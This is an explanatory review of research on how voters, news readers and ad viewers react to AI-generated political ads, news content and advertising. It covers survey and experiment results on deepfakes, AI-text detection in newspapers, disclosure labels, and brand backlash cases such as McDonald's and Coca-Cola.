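It is less clear that this leads voters to think worse of anyone. The most thorough test is *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2025), for which Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke ran three studies of Americans between April and June 2024. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance so that they could not adjust them to suit the results.

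The first study was a survey of 1,199 people. Each read short descriptions of nine campaign uses of AI, drawn from a list of 15 that covered deception, voter outreach and internal campaign work. They said how much each use worried them and whether it violated campaign norms. Respondents rated deceptive uses worst. Deepfakes that attack an opponent worried 72 per cent, and 68 per cent thought they violated norms. The figures for deepfakes that promote a campaign's own candidate were almost the same, and respondents rated fake grassroots support on social media slightly worse.

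Many people also objected to non-deceptive uses, with 53 per cent considering even AI transcription a norm violation and 57 per cent saying the same of benign deepfakes. Deceptive uses were rated only about ten points worse on average. A campaign that uses AI harmlessly therefore still faces disapproval from much of the public and gains only limited credit for not deceiving anyone.

In the second study, researchers randomly assigned 1,985 people to read about campaigns using AI for deception, outreach or internal work, or to read nothing. Those who read about deception were more worried than every other group and more likely to see a norm violation. They also felt less in control of their own lives. But their opinions of the parties and of the fairness of elections did not change significantly.

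For the third study, the researchers recruited 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, some read about the same conduct by Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Partisans recognised that their own side had violated norms, yet they liked their party as much as before. Independents and supporters of the other party did not rate the offending party lower either. Because a small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect, the researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether any change is small enough to count as negligible. They found no substantial shift in any group.

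The people who read about deception did want stricter rules for AI. In the second study, 38 per cent of them supported an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI systems, compared with 29 per cent of those who had read nothing. In the third, Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party they had read about. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that a party can gain from deceiving voters while others suffer the consequences, including people who want to use AI harmlessly.

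They also write that AI deception erodes public trust, which goes further than their results, since neither trust in the fairness of elections nor liking for the parties fell significantly. The experiments may also have missed some kinds of punishment. As the researchers point out, participants read a short text instead of watching an ad. Real voters may see the same deepfake many times and then hear their friends and the news discuss it. Liking for a party is also slow to change. Someone who has voted Republican for 30 years is unlikely to change their opinion of the party after reading a paragraph about some candidates' videos, but might think less of a candidate who made one.

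### What happens when the label is on the ad

In 2024, Brennen and colleagues at New York University showed people ads from invented candidates, some with an AI label. The labels worsened viewers' reactions to the candidates who ran the ads, most clearly when the ad attacked an opponent. In an interview for Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen said the effects were "pretty small", partly because many viewers did not notice the labels.

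People lowered their opinion of candidates from their own party and of candidates with no party, but not necessarily of candidates from the other party. Jungherr and colleagues had expected partisans to do the reverse, excusing their own side and condemning their opponents. One possible reason is that people already think so little of the other party's candidates that a label can't lower their opinion much further. If so, a label hurts a candidate most among the voters they are counting on.

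When asked what the law should require, Brennen's participants gave the least support to labelling only deceptive uses of AI, which is what most of the states with rules had chosen. Labels on every use would be simpler for voters to understand, but they would also apply to uses that aren't deceptive, such as the generated handshake.

A 2026 study by the AAPC's foundation found that a disclaimer lowered approval even of an ad made without AI. The foundation belongs to the trade association of the people who make campaign ads, and 83 per cent of the political professionals in an AAPC survey used AI tools at work at least once a week. The foundation therefore has an interest in this finding, which helps ad makers argue against broad disclosure rules. The comparison is still useful because the ad contained no synthetic media. Viewers can't have been reacting to strange hands or a stiff voice,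 so the drop in approval must have come from the disclaimer.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree partly because their participants were judging different things. Participants in Jungherr's third study judged parties they had known all their lives, while Brennen's judged invented candidates they knew only from the ad. When people know so little about a candidate, an AI label can make up a large part of their impression. Voters usually know a senator better than a newcomer in a primary or a city council race, so a label would probably hurt the newcomer more.

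The participants also received different information. Jungherr's read that candidates had used AI to deceive people, as a voter might in a newspaper, but didn't see what the AI had produced. Brennen's saw the ad and its label together, so any doubt the label raised applied directly to the message they were watching. The neutral label did more damage than the accusation of deception, which suggests that the timing and target matter more than how serious the accusation is, though no single experiment has varied all of these while keeping everything else the same.

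The penalty also depends on whether viewers notice the label, and Brennen stressed that design and wording matter a great deal. The average effect in his experiment combines people who saw the label with people who missed it, so the penalty among those who saw it may be larger. Real campaigns have good reason to make a notice hard to see. The Senate committee's small type and Paxton's 20-second delay both make it likely that some viewers took in the message without the disclosure. The penalty in a real race could therefore be even smaller than in the laboratory.

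None of this shows whether generated attack ads help the campaigns that run them. An ad might reduce support for its sponsor a little and support for its target more, in which case a campaign that only wants to win would still run it. Ridout warned that an ad's claims may influence voters even when they recognise that AI made it. A label protects viewers from mistaking the scene for a real one, but it does not show whether the claim about the candidate is true.

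### Voters who say AI fooled them

In an October 2026 Scripps poll, about four in ten voters said that synthetic media had fooled them. Scripps first reported the figure as 40 per cent and later as 43, but relying on people to report their own mistakes creates a bigger uncertainty. The true share could be higher, because people who still believe a fake would answer no, or lower, because some who answered yes may have wrongly decided that a genuine clip was fake. The poll can't show which is the case.

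The poll also can't show how being fooled affected voters. A voter might have believed a generated video for the ten seconds before a notice appeared, or for the whole campaign. The video might have been about a candidate they would never have supported. To find out whether people can recognise generated ads, researchers would have to show them a mix of real and generated ones and count the errors.

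In a Marist University survey from March 2026, cited by FiftyPlusOne and taken before most of these ads had appeared, 85 per cent of Americans thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. People who expect fakes may be quicker to conclude that one fooled them, which is another reason to be careful with the Scripps figure.

### After the vote

Talarico, one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won his race. Republicans, who had paid for most of the generated ads, suffered heavy losses across the country, and Hilton and Pratt also lost. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology and had much left to try.

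These results are weak evidence that voters punish generated ads. In a bad year for a party, its candidates would have lost seats with or without the ads. Candidates who expect to lose may also be more willing to risk an unusual ad, which would make the ads look less effective than they are. In Texas, the deepfakes were not enough to defeat Talarico. He might have won by more without them, or they might have helped him by letting him present himself as the victim of a lie.

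Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won Indonesia's presidency soon after the party posted its generated endorsement, but the result doesn't show whether the video won him any votes. A better test would compare similar areas where a campaign did and did not show a generated ad, preferably chosen at random, by surveying voters in both about the ad's sponsor and its target. Campaigns already test their ads in similar ways, so some may know the answer, but they have little reason to publish it.

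## How do newsrooms use generated content, and do readers trust them less for it?

Newsrooms use generative AI mostly to write, edit, summarise and translate text, and they rarely tell readers. In the summer of 2025, a detection program flagged about one in eleven American newspaper articles as at least partly AI-written. Researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven mentioned any use of AI. Readers say they are uncomfortable with AI-made news, and in experiments they usually trust an article a little less when it is labelled as partly AI-produced. The label's effect on trust in the outlet is smaller and less consistent. Readers are also bad at recognising synthetic pictures, so an outlet may lose trust over a genuine photograph.

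### How much of a newspaper AI writes

Journalists can use AI at almost every stage of their work. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) lists suggesting story ideas, analysing data, checking facts, writing drafts and headlines, translating, making pictures and audio, correcting style and choosing which stories each reader sees. Ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland took part in the research for *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, by Trusting News, a group that advises journalists on earning trust. These newsrooms most often used AI for summaries and translations, and a reader could easily miss either use.

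The largest count of AI writing in newspapers comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, classed 5.2 per cent of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mixture of human and AI writing.

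Small papers accounted for most of the flagged articles. Pangram flagged 9.3 per cent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 per cent at larger ones. Weather stories had the highest rate of any subject, at 27.7 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent for stories about war and conflict. Articles in languages other than English, most of them Spanish, had a rate of 31 per cent. Translation software does not seem to explain that rate, because Pangram was less likely to flag 300 English articles after the researchers machine-translated them into 12 languages.

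All of these figures depend on how often the detector is wrong. Pangram's makers say it wrongly flags 0.001 per cent of human-written news articles, but two of them also co-wrote the audit. Other researchers found a false positive rate of 0.08 per cent. Russell and colleagues also tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT to write one, and it flagged five, or 0.1 per cent. If it wrongly flagged human-written newspaper articles at that rate, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be mistakes.

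A second detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98 per cent of sampled articles that Pangram had classed as human-written, but on only 78 per cent of those Pangram had flagged as AI. The researchers think the two programs treat texts that mix human and AI writing differently. Even if Pangram was wrong every time the two disagreed, about 7 per cent of all the articles would still contain AI writing.

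However, a detector can't show what the AI did. The reporter of a mixed article may have corrected an AI draft, used AI to polish their own draft, or not used AI at all. The researchers found one article, apparently written by a person, with a quotation that looked AI-generated, probably because the person quoted had used AI to write a statement.

The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, for any disclosure of AI use. Only seven articles, or 3.5 per cent, mentioned AI. The researchers found no public AI policy for 186 of the newspapers. Twelve had a policy that allowed AI, and two banned it. Pangram had flagged an article from each of those two, but this doesn't show that either broke its own rule, because about two of the 200 articles would be false alarms at the 0.1 per cent error rate.

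Editors may not always know they are publishing AI writing. At the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, Pangram flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion pieces that summer but only 0.7 per cent of news articles. Most of the writers it flagged were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists, while regular columnists had rates below 0.5 per cent. Russell and colleagues suggest asking guest writers to declare any AI use when they submit an article.

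### When readers found out

One of the best-known cases of undisclosed AI use involved material from outside the newsroom. In November 2023 the technology site Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by writers who did not seem to exist. One writer's portrait was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, removed the reviews and ended its partnership with AdVon Commerce, which had supplied them. Arena said AdVon had assured it that people wrote the reviews, so the extent of AI use in the text remained in dispute.

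In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist, although the authors it named were real. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for King Features, which sells ready-made material to newspapers, and had not checked it. The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its digital edition and said it would not charge subscribers for it. King Features stopped working with the writer.

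Labeling the content as AI-generated would have done little to fix either problem. Readers of the Sun-Times list would still have looked for books that didn't exist, and the Sports Illustrated reviewer would still have been fake. Both publishers could fairly blame a supplier, but readers had bought the publications themselves and had good reason to think less of them for not checking what they printed.

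Russell and colleagues also found cases that had attracted less attention. Pangram classed every article they checked from one outlet, the Argonaut, as AI-generated, and they could find no details about its staff. Pangram also flagged replies in the popular advice column Dear Annie. Someone who writes to an advice column about a family quarrel presumably wants to hear from a person, so they might feel cheated even if the advice was good.

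### What readers say they want

For its *Generative AI and news report 2025*, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, had YouGov survey about 2,000 people each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. Only 12 per cent were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 62 per cent for news made entirely by a person. The figure was 21 per cent for news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 43 per cent for news made mostly by a person with some help from AI. Since 38 per cent did not say they were comfortable even with news made entirely by a person, some of the discomfort must be with the news itself.

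A year later, the share of people comfortable with fully AI-made news was still 12 per cent, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) added Australia, Finland and Norway. Still, people had not obviously become more comfortable with AI-made news, even though their own use of AI was growing rapidly. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that the share of people using systems such as ChatGPT every week rose from 34 to 51 per cent across the original six countries.

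Simon reports that 72 per cent of people who get news directly from AI trusted the answers they received, although this group made up only 9 per cent of people in the six original countries. They have chosen to use AI, mostly because it is quick and easy, whereas a newspaper's readers have no say in how it produces its articles. Those readers may also suspect that the savings from using AI go to the publisher. In the 2025 survey, people who expected AI to make news cheaper to produce outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 39 percentage points, and people who expected it to make news less trustworthy outnumbered those who expected more trustworthy news by 19 points.

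Readers are also most comfortable with AI when it does not change what the news shows or who presents it. In 2025, 55 per cent were comfortable with journalists using AI to correct spelling and grammar, 53 per cent with using it to translate and 41 per cent with using it to write headlines. Only 26 per cent were comfortable with AI creating a realistic image when no photograph was available, and 19 per cent with an artificial presenter or author.

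Most people say they rarely see AI labels on news. In 2025, 77 per cent used news daily, but only 19 per cent said they saw a label on it every day, and another 9 per cent said every week. The share who saw labels daily ranged from 6 per cent in Britain to 33 per cent in Japan. In the 2026 survey, 24 per cent across nine countries remembered seeing a label in the past week. This fits the low rate of disclosure in American newspapers, but people may also overlook labels or forget them.

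Few people seem to assume that newspapers are hiding AI use. About 15 per cent said they always or often suspected that a story without a label was at least partly AI-generated. But only 33 per cent thought journalists always or often checked AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57 per cent among people who strongly trusted the news and 19 per cent among those who strongly distrusted it. People who already trust the news are therefore the most likely to believe an outlet that says a journalist checked its AI-assisted article.

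### A real photograph and its AI copy

Surveys about AI in general can't show how readers would react to a particular picture in a particular article. *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,870 adults in Britain. Everyone read the same real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site that publishes work by academics. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the picture. Two used the original agency photograph, with or without the photographer's credit. The other two used a closely matched image of the same scene, made with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, with or without a label identifying it as AI-generated.

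Participants knew before reading that they could request the site's free weekly newsletter afterwards, and the main measure of trust was whether they did. Those who requested it expected it to take up some of their time, so the request is somewhat closer to real behaviour than a rating. After choosing, participants said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated and then rated the outlet's accuracy, trustworthiness and quality.

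| | Asked for the newsletter | Thought the picture was AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Real photograph, no credit** | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| **Real photograph, agency credit** | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| **AI image, no label** | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| **AI image, AI label** | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Neither the AI image nor the label had a statistically significant effect on newsletter requests. The experiment was large enough to rule out an average change of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

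The right-hand column is more surprising. Without a credit or label, people were about as likely to call the real photograph AI as they were to call the AI image AI. Even with a label saying that the image was AI-generated, only about half said afterwards that it was. The participants weren't rushing, since they spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, but many must have missed the line under the picture or forgotten it. The agency credit did not help much either, lowering the share who mistook the real photograph for AI by only about four points. (Signed provenance labels are an attempt to give readers a stronger assurance than a credit line.)

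Adena and colleagues then divided participants by whether they had identified the picture's origin correctly. Among those who were right, people shown the AI image requested the newsletter about 10 points less often than people shown the real photograph. Among those who were wrong, people shown the AI image requested it about 10 points more often. These results do not necessarily mean that AI pictures attract readers as long as nobody notices them.

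The second comparison is between people who mistook an AI picture for a real photograph and people who thought a real photograph was AI. Both comparisons show the same gap between readers who thought the picture was real and readers who thought it was AI. Once the researchers grouped people by what they believed, the picture they had actually seen made no clear difference. Ratings of the outlet followed the same pattern. The researchers explain this with a model in which readers take AI use as a sign of a worse outlet.

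This gap is much weaker evidence than the newsletter figures in the table. The researchers could randomly assign pictures but not beliefs, which they asked about only after participants had seen the picture and decided about the newsletter. Someone who already distrusted the media might have turned down the newsletter and also been quicker to call the picture fake, in which case a different picture would not have changed that reader's mind. Many answers must also have been guesses, because the question allowed only yes or no.

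The researchers also used the random assignment to estimate the effect of believing the image was AI. The label on the AI image led more people to say it was AI, and because chance alone decided who saw the label, earlier distrust can't explain the label's effect on ratings. The researchers estimated that believing the picture was AI lowered ratings of the outlet, but their estimate for newsletter requests was too imprecise to be useful. In a direct comparison, people shown the labelled AI image also rated the outlet lower on average than people shown the credited photograph.

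There are still reasons to be careful about these ratings. The method assumes that the label affected the outlet's rating only by changing what people thought about the picture, but one participant took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article. All participants also rated the outlet shortly after being asked whether the picture was AI-generated, which may have raised suspicions in people who would not otherwise have considered it. The experiment used only one picture, one article and one reputable outlet.

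### From AI-written headlines to AI-assisted articles

Earlier experiments tested text, starting with headlines. In a 2024 experiment, Altay and Gilardi found that labelling headlines "AI-generated" made them seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether a person or an AI had written them. According to Prajod and colleagues' summary, Altay and Gilardi's explanation is that readers took the label to mean AI had produced the content with no human supervision. If so, the label misled some of them, because a headline that an editor had written with some help from AI could have received the same label.

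Toff and Simon extended this research to whole articles in 2025 and found that readers trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, even though readers rated them as accurate and fair. The penalty was smaller when the articles also listed the sources used to produce them. Sources give readers a reason to believe an article regardless of who wrote it, and readers can check them for themselves. Listing sources would help less with generated pictures, which have no comparable sources to list.

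Most of these studies tested content that was supposedly all AI-generated, but newspapers more often use AI for part of the work. Trusting News and Benjamin Toff studied disclosures of this partial use on real articles. Ten newsrooms wrote notes explaining how they had used AI, and most of the notes said that a journalist had checked the result. Each note linked to a survey, in which 42 per cent of respondents said the disclosure made them less likely to trust the story and 30 per cent said it made them more likely to.

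The readers who answered were not typical. They had chosen to follow a link about AI, so many probably had strong opinions, and 80 per cent had a university degree. Thirty per cent thought news organisations should never use AI. The survey also had no comparison group, so the figures show how readers thought the note had affected them, which may differ from its actual effect. The figures are most useful as evidence that the same note can reassure one reader and put off another.

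Trusting News and Toff also ran two randomised experiments with broader samples of Americans. In the first, 3,995 people read stories from an invented news organisation. Those who saw a note saying that AI had transcribed interviews or analysed documents found the organisation slightly less trustworthy than people who saw no note. The difference for stories that AI had drafted was not statistically significant. This is odd, since drafting a story seems a much bigger role for AI than transcribing an interview, and suggests that the experiment was not precise enough to rank such small effects.

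The second experiment had 2,008 participants and used real articles from USA Today and Swiss Info, with the outlets' names on them. Disclosing that AI had translated an article made almost no difference to how trustworthy people found the outlet, and the decrease for AI summaries was not statistically significant. The familiar names may have reassured readers, as may the links to each outlet's AI policy, which the first experiment did not include. Translation and summaries may also seem more harmless. Because the researchers changed all of these at once, the results can't show which mattered.

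### Does a fuller explanation help?

Trusting News found in earlier research that 94 per cent of people wanted journalists to be open about using AI, and that most wanted to know why they had used it and whether a person had checked the result. In the first of its experiments, confidence in the news organisation was lowest among people who saw a note saying only that AI had been used. It was higher when the note also explained how and why the newsroom had used AI and who had reviewed the work, but highest among people who saw no note or a note saying that nobody had used AI.

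Prajod and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a laboratory study of 40 people. They compared a one-line disclosure with a paragraph that described the AI's tasks, said a person had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. Only the paragraph lowered trust, and only in lifestyle articles. Average trust in political articles was almost the same with no disclosure, one line or the full paragraph. Yet of the 34 people whose answers were analysed, 22 said they preferred the detailed version and 11 preferred the single line.

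One explanation is that readers learned very little from the short version. For lightly edited articles, it said only that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process", and one participant doubted that their mother would understand it. The longer version for the same articles mentioned structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking, which is probably more than many readers had imagined. A vague line may protect trust because readers can assume that the AI did something trivial. If the aim is for readers to know how far they can rely on the article, that is a poor reason for a newsroom to prefer the short version.

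The Trusting News experiment is stronger evidence than the smaller study because it had about a hundred times as many participants and randomly assigned different people to different levels of detail. The smaller study recruited its participants from around a research institute, and its fixed order of sessions may have affected the results. More detail probably helps readers who have already noticed that an article involved AI, but the smaller study suggests that a long list of the AI's tasks can also alarm people.

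Eight of the 11 participants who preferred the single line suggested something like a short label that opens into a fuller explanation. But fewer people see an explanation they have to open. In the second Trusting News experiment, more than 80 per cent of people noticed a disclosure at the side or bottom of an article, compared with 44 per cent for one that appeared only when they moved the cursor over an icon. On translated articles, only 26 per cent noticed the hidden version.

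Newsrooms could also show the division of work in a diagram, but the design can distort it, so a newsroom could choose a flattering one without stating anything false. Kusters and colleagues had 32 people try a written disclosure, two kinds of timeline and a chatbot that answered questions about how a newsroom had made the article. The written disclosure was the worst at showing how people and AI had shared the work. But the timeline arranged by who did what made AI's part seem larger in articles that people had mostly written, and the one arranged by task made the human part seem more prominent in articles that AI had mostly written.

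### Which readers trust a newsroom less

The effect of a disclosure varies widely between readers. In the first Trusting News experiment, people who knew most about how journalists work had the most confidence in the news organisation when they saw no label and the least when they saw one. People who knew little about journalism barely reacted to the label. The loss of confidence was also greatest among people who generally trusted the news, and fuller explanations helped them most.

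This is a problem for newsrooms because knowledgeable and trusting readers are probably also the most likely to pay for news. People who already distrust the news have less trust to lose, so an outlet that looked only at the average might conclude that labelling generated content has little effect on trust, while losing the confidence of some of its most loyal readers.

Readers' reactions to AI disclosures also varied with their age and how often they used AI. Among readers who answered the survey on the ten newsrooms' sites, 31 per cent of those under 35 said a disclosure made them much less likely to trust the story, compared with 20 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Yet people who used AI every week reacted more favourably than people who didn't, even though they tended to be younger. Young readers who avoid AI may therefore be especially hard to reassure. The survey can't show whether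 using AI makes people more tolerant of it or tolerant people are more likely to use it.

### Trust in the article and trust in the outlet

Most of these studies suggest that people trust an article or headline less after reading that AI made it or helped to make it. The drop in trust is clearest when the label suggests that AI did everything. It is smaller, and sometimes undetectable, when AI had a limited task such as translation or when readers can see the sources.

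The results for outlets are more mixed. Prajod and colleagues found that average trust in the invented outlets hardly changed. In the Trusting News experiments, trust fell slightly for an invented outlet but not measurably for two real ones. Adena and colleagues found that people rated a real outlet lower when it used a labelled AI image than when it used a credited photograph, though they were no less likely to want its newsletter. The studies used different tasks, labels and outlets, so they can't show whether a good reputation protects a newspaper from losing trust when it discloses its use of AI.

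An outlet probably has more to lose if readers come to think of it as an AI outlet. Prajod and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people trusted news outlets run by AI less than outlets with trained journalists, especially for political news. In their own study, participants were willing to subscribe in 22 per cent of sessions where a detailed note said that AI had written most of the articles, compared with 50 per cent of sessions without a disclosure. One participant saw no reason to pay an outlet that used AI for most of its work, since they could get the news from AI themselves. That objection is partly about value for money, so more openness would not answer it.

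None of these experiments followed readers long enough to see how they react when every other article carries a label for a year. Adena and colleagues mention a field experiment by Campante and colleagues that measured real news consumption, but it tested the effect of drawing attention to AI-generated misinformation, not of a newspaper's own use of AI. Nobody yet knows whether small losses of trust in individual articles add up to distrust of the newspaper, or whether readers get used to the labels.

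Some of the lost trust may be deserved. Experiments on labels keep the content the same, but real AI-written articles may be less accurate than others. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and found that 41 contained at least one made-up or incorrect claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong date, compared with five of 100 human-written articles. Small papers with few editors use AI more, so weaker checking, which would also let human errors through, may explain part of the difference. Readers still have good reason to be wary of an AI-written article in a local paper, but probably not of an AI translation that a journalist has checked. If a label states only that the newsroom used AI, readers can't tell which of the two they are reading.

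## How do advertisers use generated people and scenes, and does a label cost them?

Advertisers use generative AI to make product pictures, backgrounds, voices and people who do not exist. Several large brands drew angry reactions online for doing this in 2025. The measured effects of AI labels are less dramatic, and they conflict. In a 2026 study of 900 Americans, labels did no detectable harm to a video ad. But in a field test with shampoo banners, ads labelled as AI-made drew almost a third fewer clicks than unlabelled ads made by people.

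### What viewers expect from an advert

Readers expect a news photograph to show something that happened, but most people know that advertisers stage their scenes. Viewers don't assume that the family in a gravy advert is really related, so replacing the actors with generated people misleads them very little. A generated image can mislead them more when the person or product serves as evidence. A woman who says a cream cleared her skin should be a real person who used it, and the sofa in a catalogue should look like the one that is delivered.

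Viewers may also object that AI has taken work from actors, photographers and animators. A label can't resolve that objection and may prompt it.

Americans also object more to AI-generated people than to other uses of AI in advertising. In the 2026 survey behind Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising*, 75 per cent accepted businesses using AI for brainstorming and early drafts if they clearly disclosed it, and 53 per cent accepted AI making the final text, images or videos. But 62 per cent, including 73 per cent of adults under 30, said it was unacceptable to create people or voices with AI, even with clear disclosure.

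Overall, 49 per cent of respondents viewed AI-made ads negatively and 19 per cent positively. Advertisers seem to expect a more positive response. According to PPC Land, 82 per cent of them believed consumers felt positive about AI-generated ads, but only 45 per cent of the Gen Z and millennial consumers surveyed did.

### McDonald's, Valentino and Coca-Cola

McDonald's in the Netherlands released a 45-second Christmas commercial, made entirely with generative AI, on 6 December 2025. McDonald's pulled it three days later, according to eWeek's *McDonald’s Pulls AI Christmas Ad After Mockery Over ‘Creepy’ Holiday Scenes* (2025). Viewers quoted by The New Daily (2025) called it "creepy" and "poorly edited", and one of them also hated its message that Christmas, unlike McDonald's, is awful.

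The company's statement was mostly about that message. The company told the news agency AFP that it had meant to show the stress of the holidays, but had noticed from "the social comments and international media coverage" that many customers love the season. BNN Bloomberg (2025) published the statement with a defence from Melanie Bridge, head of the production company, who said that AI was "about expanding the toolbox", not replacing craft. A filmed version of the same gloomy script might have annoyed people too, so it is hard to say how much of the anger was about AI.

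Valentino, the Italian fashion house, labeled a short Instagram video ad as AI-generated. It showed models emerging from handbags and human arms twisting into the brand's logo. McGraw Hill (2026) reports that many viewers found the ad cheap and unsettling for a brand known for craftsmanship, and that Valentino withdrew it. These viewers apparently thought that a company charging luxury prices should have paid people to do the work. They can't have been complaining of deception, since the scenes were impossible and the ad was labeled.

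Coca-Cola used AI in 2025 to remake "Holidays Are Coming", one of its best-known Christmas commercials. After a hostile reaction, it dropped generative AI from its main 2026 commercial (Blake, 2026, *Generative AI Christmas Ad Dropped by Coca-Cola for 2026*). The new "Enjoy Joy" spots show family and friends enjoying seasonal activities (Kelly, 2026, *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*).

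Coverage of all three campaigns relies on viewers' comments and company statements, not on sales figures or customer surveys. In its explanation, McDonald's mentioned only comments and press coverage. A company may reasonably withdraw an ad to end bad publicity even if sales haven't fallen, so a withdrawal is poor evidence of lost trust or lost sales.

Some brands now advertise that they avoid AI. The underwear brand Aerie, which stopped retouching the people in its ads in 2014, has promised not to use AI-generated bodies or people. In an ad described in Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*, Pamela Anderson prompts a chatbot to create models, who turn out to be real people. Coterie, which sells baby products, has pledged not to use AI-generated images in its social media marketing, and its chief executive described this as a way to win the trust of sceptical parents. These promises show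 what the companies think their customers want, but not whether customers reward them for avoiding AI.

### The MediaScience study

MediaScience, an American advertising research company, tested the effect of labels directly. It divided 900 people in the United States between an unlabelled video ad and four labelled versions, three with text and one with an icon. Marketing Dive gives the results, in percentages of each group:

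| | Knew the ad was AI-generated | Recalled the brand unaided | Positive about the brand | Liked the ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No label** | 36 | 54 | 51 | 63 |
| **Text, first three seconds** | 46 | 60 | 51 | 70 |
| **Text, seconds four to six** | 40 | 61 | 49 | 70 |
| **Text throughout** | 49 | 61 | 49 | 69 |
| **Icon throughout** | 38 | 54 | 44 | 56 |

Awareness that AI had made the ad rose by 10 percentage points with the three-second label and 13 points with the continuous one, relative increases of 28 and 36 per cent. TV Technology's *Study* presents the figures in the first column as "ad memory" scores, but this must be a mistake, because the 28 and 36 per cent rises in awareness come from the same figures. The real memory scores were slightly higher with text labels than without, and the icon made no difference to recall. In every group, between 87 and 92 per cent of people recognised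 the brand when tested.

MediaScience found no significant difference between any labelled group and the unlabelled one on brand choice, memory, attitude to the brand, liking or perceived production quality, but this doesn't show that labels are harmless. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 180 people, and differences of up to about ten points could easily be chance. The icon group scored seven points lower on liking and brand attitude. That gap could be chance, but the study could also have missed a real loss that an advertiser would care about.

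The labels also made few additional viewers aware that AI had made the ad. About half of those who saw a label throughout still did not realise it, and more than a third of those who saw no label did, so the continuous label added only about 13 informed viewers in every hundred. If learning about the AI had made those viewers 30 percentage points less likely to like the ad, the group's average would have fallen by only four points, which was probably too little for the study to detect.

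MediaScience also has an interest in the result, because it sells AI-made ads and benefits if advertisers stop worrying about labels. It ran the study with the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre at Adelaide University, and with MediaPET.ai, its platform for making AI video ads. Neither trade report names an outside funder. When MediaScience (2025) launched the platform, it advertised the institute's finding that premium ads remade with MediaPET.ai kept 98 per cent of their perceived production quality. Its chief executive, Duane Varan, did add a condition, saying that labels are no problem "provided the ad is good".

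This suspicion applies less to the participants' views on labelling. Sixty per cent wanted a label when AI simulates humans, 46 per cent when it generates animals, and 45 per cent each for product placement and voices. Only 21 per cent wanted one for colouring and lighting. New York's 2026 law on synthetic performers roughly matches these preferences, since it requires disclosure only for generated people.

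### When researchers counted clicks

Researchers found a larger penalty when they measured what people did. Hyesoo Lee, Anindya Ghose and two colleagues compared ads made by human experts, the same experts' ads modified by AI, and ads created entirely by AI. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that the fully generated ads won up to 19 per cent more clicks than the human ones, while the modified ads did no better. Telling people about the AI cut the share who clicked on an ad by 31.5 per cent.

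The 31 per cent drop in clicks reported in The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* compares labelled AI ads with unlabelled ads made by people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the label. If the labelled ads were otherwise like the AI ads that had beaten the human ones by 19 per cent, the label itself reduced clicks by about 42 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because the abstract in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025) gives both published figures as upper limits. The field test also involved only shampoo ads on Google's display network. In a separate test of identical images, people rated them lower when they knew that AI had made them.

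Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice also found a drop in clicks in June 2026, using eight studies that combined data from Meta with experiments. Disclosure lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points, according to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*. A drop that large would be impossible on many websites, where far fewer than two people in a hundred click on an ad. It can't be compared with the 31.5 per cent without knowing the click-through rate for unlabelled ads.

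The low ordinary rate, an average of 0.71 per cent, comes from *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025), which studied ads on Taboola, a company that places adverts on news sites. None of the ads disclosed AI, so the study measured the effect of the images alone. It compared AI and human-made images that the same advertiser had launched on the same day in the same campaign, which rules out many other differences. In 1,186 such comparisons, the AI images did about as well as the human-made ones, and did better only when they did not look like AI. People judged more than 45 per cent of the AI images, which came from a 2023 generator, to be definitely or probably human-made.

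People who dislike AI can also still choose an AI-made ad. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) found that people who correctly identified an ad as AI-generated were 21.2 per cent less likely to prefer it, but about half of them still chose it over the human alternative. The comparison was not randomised, so people who are good at spotting AI may have disliked it already.

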